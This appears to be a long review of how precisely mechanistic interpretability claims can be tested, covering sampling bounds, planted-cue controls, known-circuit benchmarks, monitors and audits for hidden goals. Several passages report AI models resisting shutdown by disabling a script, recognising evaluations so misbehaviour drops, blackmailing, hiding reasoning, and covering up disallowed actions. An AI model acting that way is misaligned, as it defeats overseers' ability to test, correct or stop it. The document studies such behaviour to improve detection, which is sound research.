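At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 takes about 740 prompts, and keeping it to at most 0.02 takes about 4,600. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

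A researcher who scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reports the best one needs more prompts, because some heads will score well by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed failure probability δ by the number of heads scanned. Estimating the scores to within 0.05 then takes about 1,730 prompts instead of 740.

These figures assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about. With 4,600 sentences from 15 templates, researchers can estimate the average over those templates to within 0.02, but that margin may not hold for a new template.

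The result of a test depends just as much on the distribution of interventions. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, removed half of the 512 units in one layer, and treated each resulting smaller network as an explanation of the original. The test replaced some of the remaining units' activations in both networks with those from another image, then checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, it agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they estimate averages over different distributions of interventions, so anyone making a claim about fidelity has to specify the distribution.

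### Checking results as they arrive

Hoeffding's formula works only if researchers fix n before they look at the results. If they check after every batch and stop once the score is high enough, they are more likely to be misled by a score that is high by chance. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences. These provide an interval for every n, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain θ, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

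One way to construct such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among all sample sizes, with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth. These amounts add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Allowing the test to stop at any time increases the number of prompts needed for a margin of 0.05 to about 4,200.

Another construction uses a hypothetical gambler who bets before each trial on whether the score will be above or below some value m. If m is the true average, no betting strategy has more than a 5% chance of ever multiplying the gambler's money by 20. Researchers can therefore reject every m for which the gambler's money grows 20-fold, and the remaining values form the interval. When scores vary little, the money reaches that level quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast.

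Asiaee applied both constructions to IOI in GPT-2 Small by restoring sets of heads in corrupted sentences.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts to establish at least 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Prompts to establish at least 0.90 (betting) | Prompts to establish at least 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

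After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the first construction and 0.005 with betting. Betting improved the test's resolution without additional runs of the model.

Asiaee acknowledges that this precision doesn't identify the circuit. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered over 95% of the behaviour, even though backup heads can largely replace them. The method also caps the recovery on each sentence at 1, so a circuit would get a perfect score even if it separated the names more strongly than the full model, as the IOI circuit did in some of Miller and colleagues' tests.

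Researchers can compare two explanations by running both on the same inputs and interventions and averaging the differences in score, which usually vary less than the scores themselves. For two of the smaller digit networks, the average difference was 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.016 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero. Before running such a comparison, researchers can calculate the smallest difference they would probably detect, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for their copying circuits.

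### A planted cause

Researchers can precisely measure an effect that has nothing to do with the variable they are studying. Quirke's same-answer and same-computation controls addressed this problem for patching. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies the same reasoning to several methods, using a cause that the experimenter planted in the prompt.

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each question, a sentence stated that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases, and the third did so in 6.4%. The computation that produces the explanations may not use the expert's choice, or it may use that choice even though the explanations omit it.

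To investigate this, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and compared prompts in which the expert chose different wrong options. The effect of an intervention counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a control, built by the same procedure but without the variable's identity:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

In preliminary tests, this comparison undermined two common kinds of evidence. When Eftekharizadeh ranked components by their effect on the explanation, the top ones had 1.85 times the effect of random components of the same kind from the same layers, below the threshold of 2.0 set in advance. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the readout by 0.194 when the source prompt contained the original cue and by 0.189 when it named a different option, so almost all of the effect was independent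 of what the expert had chosen. Part of the problem was that the activations had been copied to the wrong tokens, but after Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two sources was still indistinguishable from zero.

For each option, Eftekharizadeh estimated a vector for how the activation at the last token before the answer changes when the expert names that option. The main test used the difference between two options' vectors as the direction for swapping one option for the other. On questions not used for fitting, the vectors accounted for 94% to 97% of the squared differences between activations, so the expert's choice was easy to read from the activation at that token.

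Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with the component from the paired prompt, and measured how much the probabilities of the explanation's first token changed. The change was scaled so that 1 equals the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt itself.

Eftekharizadeh used two controls. The geometry-matched control was a random direction drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations, which tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The scrambled-label control repeated the whole fitting procedure with the options in each training question randomly relabelled.

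| Model | Rise in the named answer (points) | Clearest effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | None distinguishable from zero | Failed |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.0001, from replacing | Failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.0028, from erasing | Failed: scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 0.0005, from replacing | Passed, but with larger edits than the controls |

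The strongest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the natural effect. It clearly exceeded the geometry-matched control's effect in all three runs, so a researcher who had used only this control would have concluded that the effect was specific to the expert's choice. But the fitting procedure could produce most of the effect even with scrambled labels.

The test required the scrambled direction to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. Although this requirement was not met, the real direction still had a detectably larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three runs, so some of the effect may be specific to the real direction.

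The scrambled directions may also contain information about the cue. They are weighted sums of real differences between prompts in which the expert chose different options, so they probably lie mostly within the few dimensions that encode this choice. If so, the result shows that the effect isn't specific to one pair of options, but it doesn't show that the effect is unrelated to the expert. A control fitted to prompts that differ in an irrelevant detail, such as the expert's field, would help separate these possibilities.

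### Auditing the size of the edit

Erasing different directions can change an activation by different amounts, even when the directions all have length 1, as researchers often ensure to make comparisons fair. For example, if an activation is (3, 4), erasing its component along (1, 0) removes a vector of length 3, erasing its component along (0, 1) removes one of length 4, and erasing its component along (0.8, −0.6) removes nothing.

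Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits actually made. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median scrambled-label edit was between 0.83 and 1.04 times the size of the real one, so a difference in edit size does not explain why that model failed.

The audit matters more for Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three. Replacing the component along the cue direction met the criterion in all three runs, and the scrambled control reproduced 16% to 23% of the effect. But the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the geometry-matched ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, scrambled edits of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, which includes the 50% limit. Erasing, where the real and control edits were similar in size, had no clear effect.

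This pass would be ambiguous even if the edits had been equal, because the answer stayed fixed while the expert's choice changed. The prompts therefore also differed in whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the model might have been responding to that agreement rather than to the particular option. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems without changing the criterion.

Results from this model also show why researchers should fix a test before seeing the final data. Erasing the direction had an estimated effect of 0.0018 on an earlier set of questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final set, the estimated effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

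### What a failed test establishes

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test leaves the model's use of a variable "not established", rather than showing that it is absent. The main test edited one direction at one token, in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. Later computation may read that information from elsewhere. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so the model could attend to it directly while explaining its answer.

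A failed test can still support a precise claim about the intervention. In Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for the effect of erasing the direction ran from −0.0029 to 0.0030. Researchers can conclude that erasing it changes the readout by at most about 0.3% of the natural effect, but they can't conclude that the model's explanation is independent of the expert.

### Reading probabilities or text

The effects in the planted-cue study were so small that only a continuous readout could detect them. Eftekharizadeh had originally chosen the written explanation as the primary readout. The models wrote by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so an edit that never changes the top token leaves the text identical. If an edit changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.52 and 0.48, the model still writes the first token. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of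 1,164 text measurements were exactly zero.

These zeros don't show that the edits had no effect on the model, and a shift in the first token's probabilities doesn't show that a user would read a different explanation. The text is the right measure for claims about what the model tells people, while the probabilities are better for detecting whether information has any influence at all. Eftekharizadeh reports both and does not treat a positive result on one as making up for a negative result on the other. The study also kept the strength of the edits fixed, since increasing it until the text changed would have meant searching for a positive result.

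Sampling many explanations, rather than always taking the most likely token, would make the text more sensitive. But by Hoeffding's formula, estimating to within 0.1 percentage points how often an explanation mentions the expert could take about 1.8 million samples.

Even two continuous readouts can give different scores. Asiaee compared several measures of agreement between a digit network and its simplified version. When the test swapped at most 20% of the units on average, the measures gave similar scores. At 50%, the score was 0.674 for matching predictions and 0.578 for the full probability distributions, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

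### Matching the strength of two interventions

An edit-size audit compares the lengths of edits, but two edits of equal length can change the output by very different amounts. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the definition of equal strength matters. A sparse autoencoder's trained encoder gives each direction a coefficient, and the list of coefficients is called a code. Fitting the coefficients by least squares instead produces a different code for the same activation and directions.

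Zhang and colleagues asked whether patches made from the two codes have the same effect. They selected a group of features involved in subject-verb agreement and patched the difference between a singular and a plural sentence, so that the model would switch between "is" and "are". On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, they rescaled the least-squares patch to match the encoder's patch in one of two ways:

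| What they matched | Average difference in effect (logits) | Of the encoder patch's 175 switches, number lost |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the patch | 0.181 | 11 |
| KL divergence between the outputs before and after patching | 0.021 | 0 |

A researcher using equal lengths would conclude that the choice of code sometimes changes the model's answer, but with equal KL divergence, the two codes would appear interchangeable on these inputs.

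Matching the outputs is partly circular, because the KL divergence includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", which also determine the effect being measured. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those two words from the matching, the average difference rose slightly to 0.029 and two switches were lost. In a second task, where the model chooses between "himself" and "herself", excluding the answers made agreement worse than not rescaling. On 24 inputs from that task, matching the patch's length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

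No single definition of edit strength was best, so researchers have to choose one that suits their claim. Matching edits by length tests whether direction matters for an edit of a given size. Matching them by KL divergence tests whether two edits that disturb the output equally also have the same effect on the answer. A weak control might need an extremely large edit to match on KL divergence, and some controls cannot be matched within a reasonable range. Zhang and colleagues matched only 16 of 40 inputs in the "himself" and "herself" task for codes they deliberately built to differ from the encoder's. An average over the successful matches can therefore omit the hardest cases.

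To find out whether a test identifies mechanisms correctly, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know, because two codes can agree even if neither describes the model's mechanism.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can build such networks by compiling a program into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The compiler uses MLPs for operations on single tokens and attention heads for operations that combine tokens, then arranges them in layers. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, an MLP marks each x with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks.

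The network's mechanism is known with certainty, but the network is unusual because each variable has its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream and most weights are zero. A test that works on this network may fail on one where several features share the same dimensions.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to use a known circuit. Training rewards the network for three things:

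- It gives the right answer.
- Swapping the activations of a component in the circuit changes the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping the activations of any other component leaves the right answer unchanged.

The third requirement was new. Networks trained without it scored perfectly on a common test, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but components outside the intended circuit still affected their outputs. A perfect IIA therefore couldn't distinguish these networks from ones that confined the computation to the circuit, whereas intervening on the components outside the circuit could.

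The resulting collection contains 86 small transformers. In one example that Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. But even in these models, the circuit is known only relative to certain interventions. Only components in the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other components also did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

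They used 16 of the networks to compare methods of finding circuits. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to mask, although an earlier comparison on a few tasks, including circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between them. The basic form of edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

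The poor result may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Basic attribution patching depends on gradients, and they found unusually small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the networks until the networks met all the requirements perfectly.

### Does the calibration carry over?

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a small network won't give faithful results in a large one. *MIB* provides a partial check on this argument, because it tests the same methods on a network trained to use a known IOI circuit and on ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so for those *MIB* measures how much circuits of various sizes differ in behaviour from the full model.

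| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance from full model (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Refined version, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
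| Refined version, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit but best on GPT-2 Small, which counts against the worst-case argument. *MIB* suggests that its results may be uneven because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. Information flow routes, which link components by the similarity of their vectors without intervening on the model, matched one of the best methods on the known circuit but did much worse on both language models.

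AUROC measures whether a method finds the edges that the designers intended, while the distance measures whether the edges it finds reproduce the behaviour. A method that finds another circuit in the same equivalence class could therefore do badly on AUROC and well on the distance.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a neural network to recognise circuit edges, using examples from networks with known circuits. On 16 networks held out from training, its median AUROC was 0.946. They limit their conclusions to networks with known circuits because they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. If the method learned to detect traces of the special procedure used to train the benchmark networks, it could score as well on new benchmark networks and still fail on GPT-2.

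Calibration is more informative when the known network contains the complication researchers are worried about. To find out whether a test can detect backups, for example, they could train one network with a backup and another without. The InterpBench networks each perform a single task, so researchers can't use them to test how well a method works on components that several tasks share, like the MLPs that Li and Subramani found.

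## How precise does a claim need to be for the use made of it?

How precise a test needs to be depends on how researchers will use the result. If they want a model to stop refusing harmless questions, they can use any intervention that works, even if others would work too. It is harder to support the claim that a model has no concealed goals, because that claim covers parts of the model nobody has examined.

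### The case for judging by results

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) proposes instead to judge research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models. They are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future systems. A proxy task can still test understanding. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists both this pragmatic approach and the ambitious one it departs from among six research orientations.

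One reason for the change is that complete explanations still seem far off. Sparse autoencoders leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when a component is ablated, other components can compensate, which makes causal results hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that nearly all progress so far has been on the legible structure.

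The other reason is their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, measuring progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but learned little from these scores about what autoencoders were good for. They learned more from testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, but autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

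In Nanda and colleagues' main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and nothing built from autoencoders worked better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a highly incomplete understanding was enough.

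Evidence that the model recognised the tests is enough reason to distrust the 0%. Treating 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing requires the more precise claim that the vector removed the suspicion and added nothing else that affects behaviour. Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case steering would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

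Lindsey's team also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but, unlike the chosen vector, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Having the same effect on what the model said about tests therefore did not guarantee the same effect on blackmail, the behaviour that mattered. Researchers could also subtract the chosen vector in situations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour also rises there, subtracting the vector probably does more than remove suspicion, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

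### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

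One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems or try to cover up disallowed actions in a series of incidents.

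A list of heads and edges would rarely answer that question, and the team now also describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results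 of a model's reasoning.

A description such as "the model recognised a test" does not specify which component is responsible, but it is still a claim about meaning. It becomes a causal claim if an investigator uses it to explain why the model covered something up. The investigator could test that explanation by removing the details that revealed the test and rerunning the situation. Explaining a particular incident requires a claim about a single case, so practical work can raise the standard of evidence in that respect.

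### Will success carry over to new conditions?

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic standard still depends on ruling out alternative explanations, which it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about other conditions only if we can rule out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues give an example that fits this objection. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could miss strategic deception and still score perfectly on a benchmark that doesn't distinguish detecting lies from detecting admissions. Joshi and colleagues interpret the disappointing autoencoder classifiers similarly, arguing that the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

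Held-out trials can often exclude such rivals without any claim about mechanism. To separate the two accounts of the lie detector, researchers could collect lies that contain no admission and see whether the detector catches them. If a method succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 3,000 trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.1%. This holds whatever the reason for the success, provided that future cases come from the same distribution as the trials. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly solves the problem. They say their framework can indicate which changes in conditions are likely to cause failure, but leave testing such predictions in advance to future work.

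Trials are less helpful when researchers can't sample the conditions that matter, because the model doesn't exist yet or behaves differently under test. An investigation of shutdown resistance illustrates the first difficulty. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read its reasoning and concluded that two instructions conflicted. When they stated that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. The explanation had passed a good test on Gemini, but its limits were found only by testing other models.

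Even if researchers had traced Gemini's resistance to a circuit, they would still have had to find out whether the Codex models contained a similar one. Knowing the circuit might let them look for it on ordinary prompts, even if the dangerous situation were too rare or too hard to stage. To conclude from the circuit's absence that a model won't behave this way, they would need evidence that the behaviour can't arise without it.

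The objection is therefore right that researchers must rule out some rival explanations, but these need not be rival mechanisms, and more than one explanation can remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also calls its approach pragmatic, asks for tests against explicit and meaningful alternatives. For a practical use, the meaningful alternatives are those that, if true, would change whether the method works.

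### What classification, steering and editing require

Joshi and colleagues propose that different uses need different levels of precision, and for each use they name the coarsest equivalence class they think would be sufficient. Suppose a network stores two quantities, a and b, and an analysis finds the mixtures u = a + b and v = a − b. The analysis loses no information, because a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, but neither u nor v corresponds to a single stored quantity.

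Linear mixing of the true coordinates is harmless for classification. Let a be the sentiment of a review and b its topic, and suppose the recovered coordinates u and v mix them so that u + v is a positive multiple of a. A classifier that must detect a > 0 can then learn the equivalent rule u + v > 0. Joshi and colleagues call the required class affine, meaning that the recovered coordinates may be any reversible linear mixture of the true ones, plus a constant.

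Steering requires separating the concept from everything else, but the concept's own parts can stay mixed together. Let a and b now be two aspects of politeness, courteous wording and deference. Raising u by 2 while keeping v fixed raises both by 1, and the text becomes more polite. If b were the topic instead, the same change would shift the topic as much as the politeness. Joshi and colleagues call the required class blockwise, because the analysis has to find the right group of dimensions but not the individual axes within it.

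Editing a single fact is more demanding. Let a be how strongly the model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and b how strongly it places the Louvre there. Lowering u by 2 weakens both facts by 1. To weaken only the Eiffel Tower fact, an editor has to lower u and v by equal amounts, which requires knowing how the facts are mixed. For this use, Joshi and colleagues require the elementwise class, in which each fact has its own coordinate but the order and scale of the coordinates can vary.

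This ranking is a useful first guess, and they list the weakest class that suffices in practice as an open question. The conditions of use matter as well as the kind of task. If every positive review in the training data is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, a > 0 and b > 0 may fit the data equally well, and a classifier that learns the wrong one will fail on restaurants that people liked. An editor may not need to identify separate coordinates beforehand. With a test question about each museum or monument, a search can adjust the edit until only the intended answer changes, but this protects only the facts that the questions cover.

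### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on factual recall shows that an edit can succeed without the kind of localisation that seemed to justify it. One study traced recall in GPT-2 XL to early-middle MLPs and introduced a method for changing facts by editing MLP weights. The success of the edits seemed to confirm the location.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to show where to edit it. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they measured how well restoring activations at each layer recovered a fact after noise had disrupted the prompt. They then edited the weights at different layers and measured how well each edit replaced the fact. The two results were almost uncorrelated, and the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the restoration results did. They also tried variants of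 the editing problem. In one of them, the restoration results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still the better predictor.

The experiments measure different things. Restoring an activation tests whether information at that point can bring back the old answer, while an edit introduces a new answer. The residual stream carries the edit's change forward to later layers, so a suitable edit in any of many places can override the old fact. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found may be another reason edits work in many places.

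Later work suggests that the location of an edit matters more when the edit has to meet a stricter standard. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components chosen by their effect on the output with edits to components thought to look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question was asked in another form and when the model was trained further to restore the old fact. These tests distinguish edits that look equivalent when only the answer to the original question is checked.

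An editor who wants a model to answer "Rome" to one question about the Eiffel Tower therefore doesn't need to claim anything about where the fact was stored. To say that the model's knowledge has changed, the editor should also check that it now places the tower in Italy and still places the Louvre in Paris. Joshi and colleagues point to edits that revert when someone paraphrases the question and edits that don't combine reliably, and testing only the original question would miss both problems.

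### Monitoring for a known problem

A monitor reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when they indicate a problem, such as deception. It can work even if nobody knows which mechanism produces the behaviour. In the earlier network, where a and b both copy the input x, a monitor on a detects x = 1 every time if that is the problem, whether the output depends on a, b or both. Someone who wanted to prevent the output by disabling a would need to know which of these is true, because under the OR rule b would still produce it.

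A monitor's error rates often matter more than a precise label for the direction it reads. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve the problem it is meant to detect, and that it catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and with a rate of 0.1%, about 1,000. Researchers can measure false alarms on ordinary conversations without knowing what else the direction represents.

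Missed cases are harder to measure, because the known examples may all be of the kind that the monitor detects. Relying on a monitor means claiming that every important form of the problem produces the signal. This is weaker than claiming to have found the only mechanism, but it covers more than the examples used to build the monitor. In the small network, anything that sets b to 1 and leaves a at 0 would produce the output without triggering an alarm. Developers therefore need to test the monitor on new forms of the problem, and again after further training, which could change a without changing the model's behaviour.

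### Claiming that nothing is hidden

The claim that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users is much more ambitious, because a single undiscovered mechanism would make it false. Such a mechanism might respond only to a rare trigger and stay inactive on every prompt in the test. Ablating it would then have no effect on those prompts, and the recorded activations might not reveal it. The claim also requires a definition of "mechanism", because a sufficiently flexible map between an algorithm and a network can fit the algorithm even to an untrained network.

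A search that finds nothing is informative to the extent that it would have found something. Researchers can estimate this by planting hidden goals in models and counting how often investigators discover them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial probability of a hidden goal is 5%, that the search finds 80% of planted goals, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

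(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If the search would find only 20% of goals that arise naturally, the probability falls only to about 4%. So the estimate depends on how closely planted goals resemble natural ones and on how realistic the search is. Nanda and colleagues note that in a well-known exercise of this kind, investigators had access to data that included the suspicious documents used to plant the goal. Some successful methods amounted to searching for those documents, and it is unclear whether they would work on a goal that nobody planted.

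Nanda says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Developers can make a less absolute claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, on how the company trained these models, and on its assessment of the models themselves. Only the assessment depends on examining the finished models, so the conclusion does not rest entirely on a search of their internals. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report argues that the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The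 difference between the two claims is reasonable because pervasive misalignment should show up in many of the situations testers try, while misalignment with a rare trigger might appear in none of them.

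## How should mechanistic claims be worded?

The estimate that about half of published claims can be read too strongly comes from a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. For wording, "predicts" and "is decodable from" count as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the top rung. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) had wording on a higher rung than their method.

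In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two rungs, for example when a classifier could detect a concept in the activations and the paper concluded that the model "encodes" it. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

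Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, while people defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and oversaw a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven models then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. They found gaps in 34% to 66% of the claims, and Claude Opus 4.5 found them in only 42% this time. All seven agreed on the rung of the wording for about a third of the claims. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, their own figure fell to 47%. It is fair to say that about half of the claims have a gap, but these results are too varied to justify reporting the share to a decimal place.

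The study measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not whether the finding is wrong. It counted a claim that a layer "may encode" a concept the same as a claim that the layer does encode it. One worked example came from a paper that described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. That paper had a gap, although several groups have since replicated its findings.

The ladder is also an imperfect measure of overclaiming. Its top rung combines two different kinds of excess: claims of uniqueness, such as "the circuit", and claims about what would have happened in a single case. And a claim can be too broad while staying on the same rung as its evidence. If researchers ablate a head on one sentence template and conclude that it affects IOI in general, the study would record no gap. The true share of claims that go beyond their evidence could therefore be higher or lower than half.

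### An audit of missing assumptions

Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, an economist who credits a training scheme with raising wages has to assume that the people who joined were otherwise comparable with those who did not. Economists normally state such assumptions near the start of a paper. None of the ten interpretability papers had a section devoted to them, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. By Lin and Liu's coding, five papers gave a score such as faithfulness in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause.

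Several of Lin and Liu's descriptions do not match the original papers. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never addressed possible parallel pathways. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers themselves. They also illustrated the problem with two identical circuits joined by an OR, designed their completeness test around it, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu nevertheless coded the paper as containing no test that could have refuted its claims. They may have been thinking of the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, but that work appeared a year after the IOI paper.

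Lin and Liu's descriptions of two other papers have similar problems. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Lin and Liu say that these researchers ablated single neurons and assumed that neurons were the right units, but the researchers swapped neurons' activations between prompts and ended by questioning whether neurons are the right units. Lin and Liu also say that the features Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from GPT-2. Those features came from a one-layer transformer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had trained for the purpose, and they took no position on whether features are fundamental parts of a network.

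These errors weaken the audit, because it relies on one person's reading of ten papers. The finding that none of the papers has a dedicated section is still correct, but it concerns only their headings. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested an important assumption without labelling it as one.

For a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated sections, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text had one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu interpret this weak agreement to mean that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rule was unclear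 or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

### What the proposed norms ask for

Even if neither audit gives a reliable rate, their proposals can be judged separately. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as mean ablation of one head at a time. To state the equivalence class, an author reporting a null result would say that it fits both an unused head and one with a backup. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues also includes which variations the authors tried and where the claim stops applying.

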